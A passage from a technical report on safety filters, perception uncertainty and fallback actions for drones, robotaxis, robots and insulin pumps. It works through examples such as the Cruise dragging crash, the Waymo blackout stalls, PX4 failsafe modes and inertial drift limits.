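If something blocks the view, the robot can treat the whole hidden area as possibly occupied. *OcclusionCBF* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) expands each hidden area at the highest speed that an obstacle inside it could have. Suppose a robot needs 2 seconds to stop, a hidden pedestrian could move at 3 metres per second, and their centres must stay at least 1 metre apart. The pedestrian could move 6 metres before the robot stops, so the danger zone would by then extend 7 metres from the hidden area. The safety filter slows the robot before it reaches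 the corner, so that its backup manoeuvre always stays outside this growing zone. In simulations and on real robots, the filter intervened before the hidden obstacle came into view. The guarantee in this example would not cover a cyclist moving at 8 metres per second, because it assumes a top speed of 3 metres per second.

*Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (Smaili and Berkane, 2025) presents a method for limited sensing range that gradually switches on a barrier condition as the vehicle comes within sensing range of an obstacle. The method avoids sudden changes in the commands, but it needs the exact distance to the obstacle once it is in range, so it gives no protection against measurement error.

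### Calibrating the set of possible states from data

An absolute error bound is often impossible to prove for a network that interprets camera images. Conformal prediction replaces that bound with a probability estimated from examples.

Suppose a network receives an image of a taxiway and gives a probability for each possible position of the aircraft. The developer collects calibration images that were not used in training and for which the aircraft's true position is known. Each image is usually scored as 1 minus the probability the network gave the true position, so a high score means a bad estimate. The developer then chooses a threshold so that about 95 per cent of the scores are at or below it. During operation, the set contains every position whose score would be at or below the threshold.

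If the threshold is 0.9, the set includes every position with a probability of at least 10 per cent. If the network's probabilities for an image are 55 per cent left of the centreline, 38 per cent on it and 7 per cent right of it, the set contains "left" and "centre".

With 825 calibration images, the threshold for 95 per cent is the 785th-lowest score. If a new image comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 826 places in the combined ranking, so the probability that it ranks above the threshold is at most 41 in 826, or just under 5 per cent. This bound holds for any network and any distribution of errors, but only if the new image is interchangeable with the calibration images.

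### A conformal shield for taxiing

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) combine these sets with a shield in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. They build an ordinary shield for an aircraft that knows its exact position. It permits an action if the aircraft could then keep the probability of failure within a chosen limit over the next five steps. When perception is uncertain, a second shield permits only the actions that the ordinary shield would permit at every position in the set. For example, if the ordinary shield permits straight and right on the left of the taxiway, and left, straight and right in the centre, an aircraft that could be in either place may go straight or right.

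The intended guarantee, called local safety, is that a permitted action will, with at least the calibrated probability, leave the aircraft in a state from which some later series of actions keeps the risk within the limit. The guarantee assumes perfect perception from then on, so it doesn't bound the risk of a whole journey.

Scarbro and colleagues have not yet proved even local safety for their system. The calibration images came from randomly chosen positions, but a shielded robot visits some positions more often than others, and the network may be less accurate at those positions. They suggest running the shielded system to collect new calibration data and repeating this several times, but leave this to future work.

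If perception is perfect and the shield always leaves an action available, the probability of failure over n steps is provably at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, where λ is the risk limit for each action. With λ at 10 per cent and 30 steps, this bound is 96 per cent, which gives little assurance of safety. To guarantee a failure probability of at most 1 per cent over 30 steps, λ would have to be about 1 in 3,000.

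The experiment used a simulated Turtlebot4, a small wheeled robot, in place of an aircraft. The researchers collected 5,500 images, trained the network on 60 per cent of them and kept 15 per cent for calibration. The network had to identify which of 15 states the robot was in, each combining one of five distances from the centreline with one of three headings. The researchers tried coverage levels of 95, 99 and 99.5 per cent, and risk limits of 30, 20 and 10 per cent for each action. They evaluated the finished shield with a model-checking program, not by driving the robot. The program calculated the probability of each outcome over up to 30 steps from how often the network had produced each set on test images.

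| Coverage | Leaving the taxiway or turning too far | Having no permitted action | Completing all the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Generally less likely than without conformal prediction | Unlikely | More likely than without conformal prediction |
| 99% and 99.5% | Less likely again | Very likely | Less likely than without conformal prediction |

At the higher levels, the sets contained more positions, and often no action was safe at all of them, so the robot stopped. Some of the improvement in safety came from these stops, because a stopped robot cannot leave the taxiway. Scarbro and colleagues leave open what the robot should do next, but suggest taking another measurement, halting or alerting a human operator.

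Coverage is also an average over the calibration conditions. Suppose 95 per cent of the calibration images show clear weather and 5 per cent show fog. If a network's sets always contain the true position in clear weather and never do in fog, its coverage is 95 per cent. On a foggy day its coverage is zero, but the calibration does not show this. A developer could calibrate separately for fog, but the system would then have to recognise fog reliably.

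Coverage of 95 per cent also applies to only one image at a time. If the errors are independent, the probability that 30 sets all contain the true position is only 21 per cent. At 99.5 per cent coverage it is 86 per cent. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend sets with a single guarantee that covers the whole period of operation. They also caution that a calibration based on one controller's behaviour may not hold for another, because a different controller takes the vehicle to different places. Retraining the controller may therefore require a new calibration, even though a main reason for using a monitor was to avoid such repeated work.

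### Why no monitor can escape the trade-off

Larger sets make a monitor safer but less useful. No monitor can avoid this trade-off if a safe situation and a dangerous one produce the same readings, as with the drone at 50 and 5 metres. Wan and colleagues also prove a general version, which covers readings that differ a little:

α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the probability that the monitor permits the fatal descent at 5 metres, and β is the probability that it refuses the harmless one at 50 metres. δ measures how well the readings distinguish the two heights. Each event the monitor could observe has one probability at 5 metres and another, possibly equal, at 50 metres, and δ is the largest difference between the two across all such events. It is 0 if every reading is equally likely at both heights, and 1 if no reading can occur at both.

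The inequality above holds because the monitor decides from its readings, perhaps with some added randomness. The probability that it permits the descent can therefore differ by at most δ between the two heights. This probability is α at 5 metres, so it is at most α + δ at 50 metres. Since it equals 1 − β at 50 metres, 1 − β is at most α + δ, which rearranges to the inequality.

If the monitor may permit the fatal descent no more than 1 per cent of the time, the bound gives:

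| Distinguishability δ | How often the monitor can permit the harmless descent |
|---|---|
| 0 | At most 1% |
| 0.3 | At most 31% |
| 0.94 | At most 95% |

A more sophisticated decision rule can't improve these figures, because the proof holds for any rule. More readings can help if they carry some information. For independent noise that follows a bell curve, δ after T readings is at most half the square root of T times the difference between the expected readings, measured in standard deviations. If the expected readings at 5 and 50 metres differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, δ is at most 0.05 after one reading and at most 0.5 after a hundred. The drone can also move to get more informative readings. If no movement makes the expected readings differ, δ stays at 0 for any number of readings.

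Despite the inequality, a drone with ambiguous readings can still fly safely if the designer excludes the dangerous case in advance. If the drone was certainly at 50 metres ten seconds ago and can't descend faster than 3 metres per second, it is still at 20 metres or higher, so the monitor can exclude a height of 5 metres.

The monitor can also restrict the drone to actions that are safe in both cases. Level flight over flat, open ground is safe at 5 metres and at 50, so the drone can continue without knowing which height is correct. If none of the controller's actions is safe at both heights, the monitor has to start a fallback action that the designer has separately shown to be safe. Wan and colleagues add that a designer could accept a limited risk, which their strict worst-case rule does not allow.

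### Who sets the error bound?

All these guarantees depend on an error bound that somebody has to choose. One way is to derive it from the physics of the sensor. *Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles* (2026) starts from the noise figures of typical car sensors. At 20 readings per second, a gyroscope at the noisier end of the typical range adds a random error of about 0.0045 degrees between readings. An inspector can trace such a figure to the sensor's specification, but it covers only random noise, not the error from mounting a sensor at a slight angle.

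Test data can include more kinds of error, but only those that occurred during the tests. For deliberate attacks, the designer has to assume a maximum strength, but an attacker has no reason to stay within it. Satellite navigation receivers are unusual in that they calculate a protection level for each position.

If the error bound is too small, the filter fails without warning. Suppose it allows for an error of 8 metres, but the altimeter reads 15 metres too high. If the network keeps requesting a descent, the filter lets the reading approach 48 metres, because it calculates that the drone will still be at or above its 40-metre floor. The drone is actually approaching 33 metres, 7 metres below the floor, but the filter's calculations show no violation.

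An excessive error bound reduces the airspace a drone can use. Between a floor at 40 metres and a ceiling at 120, a drone with a perfect altimeter can use all 80 metres. With an error bound of 8 metres, its readings have to stay between 48 and 112, which leaves 64 metres. A bound of 30 metres leaves only the band from 70 to 90, and a bound of 40 metres leaves a single height. An excessive bound also makes the filter intervene more often when it doesn't need to.

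Adjusting the error bound to the conditions avoids some of this problem, but the bound can then grow suddenly. Suppose the drone is hovering at an estimated 48 metres, with an error bound of 8 metres. Its sensing then deteriorates, and the bound rises to 30 metres. The lowest possible height is now 18 metres, and the filter immediately requires a climb of at least 11 metres per second. If the drone can't climb that fast, the designer needs to have either kept it higher from the start or provided a fallback action that is safe from any height within the new bound.

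## Which fallback action is safe when the vehicle cannot see?

A fallback action has to work with whatever measurements the vehicle still has. The drone in fog falls back on climbing, which requires only clear air above it and a measurement of its attitude (how it is tilted). Its gyroscopes and accelerometers measure attitude, so it can climb without its camera, satellite position or altimeter. But without an altimeter it can't tell when to stop, and if it is under a bridge, it would hit the bridge as it climbed.

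Other fallbacks need different information and fail in different ways:

| Action | Information needed | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Climb | Attitude; clear air above | The drone hits something overhead or climbs into other traffic |
| Hover | Attitude; position or speed over the ground | The drone drifts with the wind |
| Return home | Position; the stored home position; a clear route | The drone flies to the wrong place or into an obstacle |
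| Land at a chosen site | Position; knowledge that the site is clear | The drone lands on people, in water or on a slope |
| Descend without a position | Attitude | The drone comes down wherever the wind takes it |
| Stop on the road | A safe place to stand | The car blocks traffic, or another vehicle hits it |
| Pull over | The edge of the road; what is beside and under the car | The car hits or drags someone |
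| Cut the power | Empty ground below | The aircraft falls on someone |

To hover in place, a drone has to measure its position or its speed over the ground, because a drone that only keeps itself level drifts with the wind. Accelerometers can substitute for these measurements only briefly, because a constant error of 0.05 metres per second squared puts the calculated position off by 10 metres after 20 seconds and 90 metres after a minute.

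Returning home also depends on the home position stored before the emergency. According to ArduPilot's *RTL Mode (Return To Launch)*, part of the manual for an open-source autopilot, this should always be the aircraft's actual take-off location. If the software has stored a different place, the drone will fly there even if its navigation is perfect.

Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts, who research autonomous aircraft at Queensland University of Technology, write in ScienceAlert that an aircraft can't just pull over, but has to find possible landing sites, allow for people and buildings, and choose the least dangerous site, which may not be the closest. A drone that has just lost its camera can't do this. But its operator can choose landing sites before the flight, or close off the area below so that even cutting the power would hurt nobody. The fallback then depends on the sites still being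 clear when the drone needs them.

### Graded fallbacks in a small drone

A graded fallback is a sequence of actions in which each step needs less information than the one before. PX4, another open-source autopilot, has one for drones that lose their position during autonomous flight. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* gives the order for multirotors:

1. Return home, which needs a global position and a home position.
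2. Land, which needs only a local position, measured from a nearby starting point.
3. Descend, which needs no position.

Suppose a delivery drone is 60 metres above the ground when it loses its satellite signals and its global position becomes invalid. It can't return home, but a downward-facing camera still measures its movement over the ground. This gives it a local position, so it starts to land. Then fog blinds the camera. PX4 declares the local position invalid after a set time without any measurement of horizontal position or speed, or once the estimated error exceeds a threshold. The drone then descends.

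PX4's *Descend Mode (Multicopter)* explains that this last step controls the drone's attitude and brings it down, but lets it drift with the wind. At 1 metre per second, the descent from 60 metres takes a minute, and a wind of 5 metres per second could carry the drone 300 metres in that time. A faster descent would reduce the drift, but the drone would hit the ground harder.

A fixed-wing aircraft can't descend vertically. According to PX4's *Descend Mode (Fixed-Wing)*, the aircraft first circles at a constant bank angle for a set time, in case the position estimate recovers, and then sinks at 0.5 metres per second while circling. Descending from 100 metres takes more than three minutes, and the same wind would move the circle a kilometre in that time.

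The descent takes the drone below a 30-metre floor. If the monitor still enforced the floor, it would command a climb each time the fallback tried to bring the drone down, until the battery ran out. The designer therefore has to let this fallback override the floor, just as Auto GCAS may have to stop intervening when the landing gear is down.

The last step can also depend on sensing that its designers did not intend it to need. In *Sudden Motor Stop Mid-Air*, a thread on the PX4 forum, a user whose motors had stopped in flight asked why the autopilot needed a barometer for an emergency landing. A developer replied that he had recently changed this, and that Descend no longer needs an altitude estimate from version 1.16 onward. In earlier versions, a drone without an altitude estimate could apparently skip the descent and shut off its motors.

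The trigger for a fallback action needs information too. PX4 can send a drone home when its remaining flight time falls to the time needed to return. If the owner turns this function on but never enters the battery's capacity, PX4 may have no estimate of the remaining time. Without that estimate, the function never triggers, and PX4 doesn't warn the owner that it won't.

PX4 also grades its responses by severity. For most failures, the drone first holds its position for a few seconds to give the operator time to intervene. If two failures require different actions, it takes the more severe one. The development version can add a second boundary inside the edge of the permitted area. The drone stops and hovers at the inner boundary, and shuts down only if it still crosses the outer one. The two boundaries correspond to zones in a framework that many countries use to approve complex drone flights.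 The gap between them must include the stopping distance, v²/(2a), plus allowances for wind and position error. For a drone that flies at 12 metres per second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 24 metres. Both boundaries rely on the same position estimate, so a falsified satellite position could make both fail.

### The minimal risk condition and the Cruise collision

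For road vehicles, the usual goal of a fallback is a minimal risk condition, which the industry standard SAE J3016 describes as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the remaining risk doesn't have to be minimal, despite the name. Both a car parked at the kerb and one stopped in a traffic lane can qualify.

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street while trying to reach such a condition. A human driver in the next lane had hit her first and thrown her into the taxi's path. The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the events in an analysis attached to Cruise's *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024):

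| Time after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The taxi hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and its software wrongly registers a side collision |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| 3.8 s | Her body resists the movement, and the traction control reacts |
| 5.8 s | A difference between the wheel speeds makes the software order a stop |
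| 8.8 s | The taxi comes to rest, about 20 feet (6 metres) further on |

One of the software's responses to a collision was an emergency stop, which would have kept the taxi where it was. Because the software had registered a side collision, it instead selected a stop at the edge of the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but because of an error in its stored map, the software did not yet classify its position as an acceptable place to stop.

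Recognizing the pedestrian more reliably as a person would not have changed the software's choice, because it responded the same way to a collision with any object other than a vehicle. The more important error was its inaccurate track of her position. Koopman adds that the taxi's body partly hid her from its lidar at the moment of impact. Her legs remained visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but didn't identify or track them.

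Pulling over is often better than stopping in traffic, but it requires much more: a correct account of the collision, a correct map and clear space around and under the car. After the crash, there was good reason to doubt the software's account of its surroundings, and the taxi would not have needed that account to stay still. The dragging ended because of a much simpler measurement. One wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which put the software into a degraded mode that stopped the car. Koopman says the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

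The remote operators connected within about five seconds, which was too late to help because the taxi had started moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Koopman argues that the taxi should at least have needed the operators' permission before moving. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) also concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so a safeguard that checked only for broken components would not have helped either.

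### One fallback across a whole fleet

Waiting for a person is a fallback that can fail when many vehicles do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they ask a remote operator to confirm that they may proceed, then wait for an answer.

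This worked for most of the afternoon. From about 5 pm, requests arrived faster than the operators could answer them, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day but the delays added to congestion. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and told the cars to pull over and park before returning to their depots in groups.

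A small increase in requests can cause a long delay. Suppose ten operators each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 20 a minute. At 15 requests a minute, most cars get a quick answer. At 25, the queue grows by five cars every minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach an operator. The waiting cars also block others, which may then need help too. Waymo declined to tell city officials how many operators it has for each car, so outsiders can't do this calculation for the real fleet.

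Waymo (2026) told California's public utilities regulator that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The county transport authority, SFCTA, describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it probably counted stops rather than cars, since one car can stop several times. Its count of at least 63 manual retrievals fits Waymo's percentage.

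SFCTA also reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. A single car waiting at a junction would rarely have such effects. In the photographs, some robotaxis were blocking others, so one car might have to move before another could. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, suggests that this is hard to resolve if the company handles each car separately.

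The power cut was therefore a common-cause failure for the fleet, because it both created the uncertainty at the junctions and overloaded the people who were supposed to resolve it. It also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and a car without a connection can't reach an operator. Koopman told Insurance Journal, in *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), that regulators should require proof that such fleets can handle an earthquake.

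Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in these requests and a way to mark an area as having no power, so cars there need fewer confirmations. Fewer confirmations reduce the operators' workload but also remove some of the checks Waymo had introduced as a precaution.

### Eighty-nine drones in Sydney Harbour

On 25 May 2026, 89 of about 1,000 drones came down during a light show above the harbour at the Vivid Sydney festival. Clarke (2026), in *Nearly 100 drones crash into Sydney Harbour as light show malfunctions*, reports that the operator, Skymagic, blamed a change in the radio frequency the drones used.

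According to Skymagic's fullest account, in Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video*, the interference made some drones' positions less accurate, and those drones carried out a "failsafe landing". The pilots then sent a stop command, which held the rest of the fleet stationary in the air while they assessed the problem. They then ordered the unaffected drones to return home, and these landed safely.

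If Skymagic's account is right, the drones that fell into the harbour were carrying out their fallback action. Landing was probably better than hovering for a drone with a poor position estimate, because a hovering drone could have drifted into its neighbours in the tight formation. The drones that still had good position estimates could hover and then fly home. Skymagic does not say whether the landing drones still controlled their horizontal position, as in PX4's Land mode, or descended without that control, as in its Descend mode.

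The main protection was the choice of location, since most of the drones came down in water. But Cove, in *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash*, reports that six landed on boardwalks and a bridge. In Australian Aviation's *Earth-Bound* (2026), a witness says one fell within metres of people. Nobody was hurt, and Skymagic maintains that no drone left the show's safety boundary.

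ATSB (2026), Australia's transport accident investigator, classes the event as a collision with terrain and a data-link problem. It expects to finish its report in the last quarter of 2026, so the only explanation so far is the operator's. At an earlier show in Melbourne, investigators found that strong wind caused the loss of 427 drones, and that the pilot didn't know the control software could display the wind speed affecting them. Accurate positions alone would not have kept those drones in place, because a drone also needs enough power to resist the wind.

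### Insulin pumps without a glucose reading

An automated insulin pump adjusts its dose every few minutes based on readings from a glucose sensor. If the readings stop, the pump can't safely turn off and wait, because people with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin and can become dangerously ill after several hours without any. Commercial systems therefore generally return to a preprogrammed background rate and alert the user.

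Suppose a person needs 1 unit of insulin an hour to keep their glucose steady, and each extra unit eventually lowers it by 40 milligrams per decilitre. Their glucose is 200, which is high, and the controller is giving 3 units an hour when the sensor drops out for two hours:

| Response | Insulin in two hours | Eventual glucose level |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the last dose | 6 units | About 40, dangerously low |
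| Use the preset rate | 2 units | About 200 |
| Turn the pump off | 0 units | About 280 |

The last dose was right only on the assumption that the controller would reduce it as new readings arrived. The preset rate leaves the glucose high but doesn't make it worse. If the last reading had been 80 and falling, pausing the pump would have been the better first step, because low glucose can become dangerous faster than high glucose. The best fallback depends on the last reliable reading and how old it is.

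The monitor in Phan and colleagues' simulated artificial pancreas also needs a current glucose level to start its predictions. Without a sensor, it would have to test each proposed dose against every level the patient could have reached since the last reading. That range soon becomes so wide that the patient would need insulin at the high end and be harmed by it at the low end. A drone has the same problem when it could be below its floor or above its ceiling. The preset rate, which a doctor has chosen in advance, is then a compromise that doesn't guarantee safety at either end.

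### When the fallback can't be undone

A drone can resume its flight after hovering, but not after cutting its motors. If a fallback is irreversible, triggering it by mistake may do as much damage as the accident it was meant to prevent. The Mars lander Schiaparelli, for example, released its parachute and shut off its thrusters while still kilometres above the surface.

Frequent checks can produce many false alarms even when the error rate is low. Suppose a monitor checks a drone's sensors ten times a second and wrongly reports a failure once in a million checks. In 1,000 flight hours it makes 36 million checks and raises about 36 false alarms. The operator loses a few minutes in total if the drone hovers for a few seconds after each false alarm, but about 36 drones if each one cuts the power.

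The designer can require three failed checks in a row before the drone does anything irreversible. If the errors are independent, this almost eliminates the false alarms but delays the response by 0.2 seconds. A drone sinking at 10 metres per second loses another 2 metres in that time, which the designer can add to the trigger height. But a sensor stuck at a wrong value will fail all three checks, so an independent measurement is more useful than further readings from the same sensor.

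It also helps to try a reversible action first, as PX4 does by holding position for a few seconds. PX4's developers turn flight termination off by default because it is dangerous, but their development version lets owners use it in place of Descend on drones with a parachute. A parachute descent at 5 metres per second from 60 metres takes 12 seconds, so in the wind of the earlier example the drone would drift about 60 metres instead of 300. However, the drone cannot recover after termination, whereas in Descend it can return to its previous mode if it regains its position estimate.

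Whether an action is reversible may depend on something the vehicle hasn't detected. Pulling over is normally reversible, because the car can stop again at any point. But when a person was under the car, every foot it moved did harm that stopping could not undo.

### When continuing is safer than stopping

Cruise's taxi should have waited for a person, but many of Waymo's cars waited too long. Whether a car should wait depends on the harm that waiting or moving could do. A car that has hit a pedestrian may obstruct traffic if it stays put, but it may kill her if it moves. A car that has stopped at a dark junction and sees no other traffic can usually cross safely, while a long wait may hold up an ambulance.

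Waiting also does more harm the longer it lasts and the more vehicles are involved. A designer can set a deadline, after which the car takes the next step in a graded sequence, such as moving slowly to the nearest place where it doesn't block anyone. The deadline has to work without a connection, and the car should not apply it after a collision. The car must therefore detect that it has had a collision and identify what kind, which the Cruise software got wrong. A cautious rule would keep the car stopped after any unexplained impact.

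A drone has to keep using energy to stay in the air, so it can stop only by coming down. Suppose it loses its satellite signals and its ground camera above a crowd whose edge is 100 metres ahead. At 10 metres per second, it needs ten seconds to get clear. An accelerometer error of 0.05 metres per second squared will put its calculated position off by only 2.5 metres in that time, so it should fly on and descend beyond the crowd. If it first hovers for a minute, waiting for the signals to return, the error grows to 90 metres, and its calculated position is no longer accurate enough to determine whether there are people below.

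## How can safe bounds be set when there is no stable external reference?

A drone that loses its satellite signals and ground camera can rely on its accelerometers for the ten seconds it needs to clear a crowd. It may have to rely on them for minutes over open water or desert, or under jamming. The monitor then can't check whether the drone is staying at least 30 metres above the ground.

Without a position, an aircraft can't look up the ground elevation on its map. Snow, shifting dunes or a new crane can make the map wrong even when the position is right. A downward-facing camera can replace satellite positioning by tracking features on the ground, but smooth sand has too few features, and over water the camera tracks moving waves.

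The designer can look for another reference or replace the limit with one that the remaining measurements can support. Either way, it matters how long the drone can navigate on inertial sensors alone.

### How inertial navigation drifts

Navigation software adds up measured acceleration over time to get speed, and adds up speed to get position. If an accelerometer has a constant bias b, the calculated speed is wrong by bt after t seconds and the position by ½bt². With a bias of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, the position is off by 18 metres after one minute and 450 metres after five.

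The gyroscopes add to this error. The software has to subtract gravity from the accelerometer readings, using an estimate of the drone's tilt. If that estimate is wrong by a tenth of a degree, about 0.017 metres per second squared of gravity remains as a false sideways acceleration, which is more than the accelerometer's own bias. A constant gyroscope bias ω makes the tilt error grow steadily, so the position error grows with the cube of time, as gωt³/6, where g is the acceleration due to gravity.

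| Time since the last fix | Accelerometer bias of 0.01 m/s² | Gyroscope bias of 10 degrees per hour | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 18 m | 17 m | 35 m |
| 100 s | 50 m | 79 m | 129 m |
| 300 s | 450 m | 2,140 m | 2,590 m |

### From an error budget to a time limit

If the drone can tolerate a position error of E metres, the accelerometer formula gives the longest time it may fly without a new fix:

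t = √(2E/b)

With an accelerometer bias of 0.01 m/s², the position error reaches a budget of 50 metres after 100 seconds. The monitor can enforce this time limit using only a clock, which works in fog, over water and under jamming. Reducing the bias to a quarter only doubles the time limit.

The real time limit is shorter because the drone's position and speed estimates already contain errors at the last fix. If the position was wrong by 5 metres and the speed by 0.1 metres per second, the position error reaches 50 metres after 85 seconds. With the gyroscope bias from the table instead, it takes only 69 seconds. The fallback action also has to finish before the limit. If it needs a usable position for 30 seconds, the monitor has to start it 30 seconds before the limit, just as it starts a climb well above the minimum height.

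Some designs combine a time limit with a check for sudden jumps. *Vision-based Goal-Reaching Control for Mobile Robots Using a Hierarchical Learning Framework* (2026) describes a robot whose learned planner has to keep it inside a fixed circle. A supervisor brakes the robot when its measured position gets too close to the edge, when position data stop for longer than a set time, or when the position or heading jumps abnormally. Slow drift may not trigger braking, because each change is small and the measured position can stay inside the circle after the robot has left it. The paper says the supervisor is not proven to keep the robot safe under arbitrary position errors.

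*Toward the Cognitive--Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a stricter rule for an autonomous racing car. The car makes an emergency stop if it loses its inertial sensors, its wheel-speed readings, or both satellite navigation and lidar, which are its two position sources. If it loses only a separate speed sensor, it continues in a degraded mode. The rule depends on flags that show whether each signal is valid and up to date, so a false position that arrives on time and is flagged as valid would not trigger it.

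A vehicle can also plan its route around the time limit. *Active Localization of Unstable Systems with Coarse Information* (2026) considers a system that gets a positive signal only in a certain region. Under the paper's assumptions, its control method guarantees that the system repeatedly returns to the signal, each time within a fixed number of steps. For example, a drone might leave the range of a radio beacon at 10 metres per second and have 100 seconds before its position error reaches 50 metres. To be sure of regaining the signal, it should aim for a point at least 50 metres inside the beacon's range. In still air, it can therefore fly 475 metres beyond the edge before turning round.

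### Limits that don't need a position

Several other limits can partly replace a floor above the ground:

| Substitute | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed, attitude and acceleration | Stalls, loss of control and structural overload | Where the drone is |
| Remaining battery energy | Running out of power in the air | Whether there is a safe landing site within range |
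| Time since the last fix | Position error, if the sensors are as good as assumed | What lies within that error |
| Distance to nearby objects | Collisions with objects the sensor detects | Undetected objects and the route |
| An area cleared in advance | Collisions with known terrain anywhere in the area | New obstacles and drifting out of the area |
| Beacons, terrain maps or magnetic maps | Position error where the signal or map is good enough | Poor coverage, uniform terrain and false matches |

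Limits on airspeed, attitude and acceleration keep the drone flyable, but it can stay within all three and still fly into a hill. These limits also need references. Attitude, for example, is relative to gravity, which accelerometers can't always identify. In a steady, balanced turn, the force on them points straight through the floor of the drone, as it does in level flight, so the software needs the gyroscopes to work out the bank angle.

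Over known terrain, the designer can define an area in advance where the drone's position hardly matters. For example, a drone that loses track of its position in the valley beside the 500-metre ridge can still use the flat altitude floor of 539 metres. It needs only its altitude to reach that floor, provided it can climb steeply enough to avoid the ridge, but it may meet other aircraft there. If higher ground begins 3 kilometres away and the wind could carry the drone towards it at 10 metres per second, the floor is reliable for only five minutes.

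### Measuring from nearby objects

A robot can measure its distance to a wall without knowing where the wall is in the building. *Reactive Robot-Centric Safety for Autonomous Navigation in Constrained and Dynamic Environments* (2026) uses these distances, measured by lidar, in a barrier function. In one experiment, a corridor looked so repetitive to the lidar that the robot's estimated position jumped by more than 100 metres. The main controller kept steering for the old target position, which took the robot towards a wall. The safety filter prevented a collision by changing the command so that the robot moved along the wall, but it could not correct the route. The robot was still following the mismatched target when it later passed safely through a doorway.

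This works for obstacles that the sensor can see now. A robot that turns or reverses must also remember obstacles no longer in view, and their remembered positions become less accurate as the robot's estimate of its own position drifts. In *Certifiably-Correct Mapping for Safe Navigation Despite Odometry Drift*, Agrawal, Kim and colleagues (2025) shrink the remembered free space to account for this drift. At every step, their software recalculates where each free region lies relative to the robot and moves the region's edges inwards by the largest error that step could have added.

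Suppose the drift is at most 1 per cent of the distance travelled. After 100 metres, the software has removed 1 metre of free space from each side of a corridor 2 metres wide, so the whole corridor counts as unknown. The robot must look at it again before treating it as free. The robot's error relative to the building can keep growing while the map of its immediate surroundings stays correct. Agrawal and colleagues considered enlarging the obstacles instead, but the obstacles would keep growing and might eventually fill the whole map.

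In their test, a person drove a rover remotely, using only its camera view and the map. With conventional maps, the rover hit obstacles it had already mapped. With the shrinking regions, its safety filter stopped it in time. The proof assumes that obstacles don't move, that the error of each step stays within a calculated bound, and that the camera detects every obstacle in view. The last assumption often fails for glass doors. High above the sea, there is usually nothing near enough to measure from.

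### Beacons, terrain and magnetic maps

Ground-based radio beacons provide a reference that does not depend on satellites. Military & Aerospace Electronics describes VOR, which helps pilots find their position relative to a station, and DME, which measures the distance to one. Distances to two stations usually leave two possible positions, where the circles around the stations cross, so another measurement is needed to tell which is correct. A low-flying drone in a valley may not receive a signal from any station.

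Terrain matching compares the ground under an aircraft with a stored map. Suppose a drone flies level, and its measured height above the ground falls by 12 metres and then rises by 5. The software looks for places on the map where the ground rises by 12 metres and then falls by 5 over the same distances. A single match gives the position. Over flat ground, every position matches, and repeated patterns can give a false match, as in the corridor. If the monitor uses the same altimeter to enforce the floor, an altimeter fault could make both the position and the height wrong.

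*Lifelong Localization in Dynamic Indoor Environments Combining Odometry with Sparse Distance Sampling* (2026) matches a few distance readings with the map of a building. The method calculates every position that fits the readings and doesn't rule any out based on the old position estimate, so it can locate a robot even after somebody has carried it to another room. It may return several positions if rooms look alike, and it needs an up-to-date map.

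Magnetic navigation uses small local differences in the Earth's magnetic field, caused mostly by rocks in the crust. It works in darkness, in fog and over water, but it needs a detailed magnetic map, and the aircraft's own metal and electric currents disturb the readings. According to *Northrop Grumman and SandboxAQ Explain How Lumberjack Is Preparing for GPS-Denied Operations* (D'Urso, 2026), the two companies tested it in the summer of 2026 on Lumberjack, an uncrewed aircraft, without GPS and together with visual navigation. The companies themselves describe the test as a success. To use such a system for an altitude floor, a designer would also need a bound on its position error, an altitude measurement and a terrain map.

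### Hakuto-R

Three accidents on the Moon and Mars show what can happen when the reference fails. None of the vehicles used a learned controller.

On 26 April 2023, Japan time, the Japanese company ispace tried to land its first Hakuto-R spacecraft on the Moon. The lander began its descent at an altitude of about 100 kilometres. As it crossed a crater rim, the ground below dropped by about 3 kilometres, and the measured height rose sharply. Mehta reports in *Moon Monday #129* that the sensor, a laser rangefinder, measured the change correctly.

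This measurement differed from the software's own height estimate by more than the designers had expected, so the software treated the sensor as faulty and rejected its readings from then on. ispace (2023) explains that this filter was meant to keep the lander stable if the sensor failed. Without those readings, the height estimate reached zero while the lander was still about 5 kilometres above the surface.

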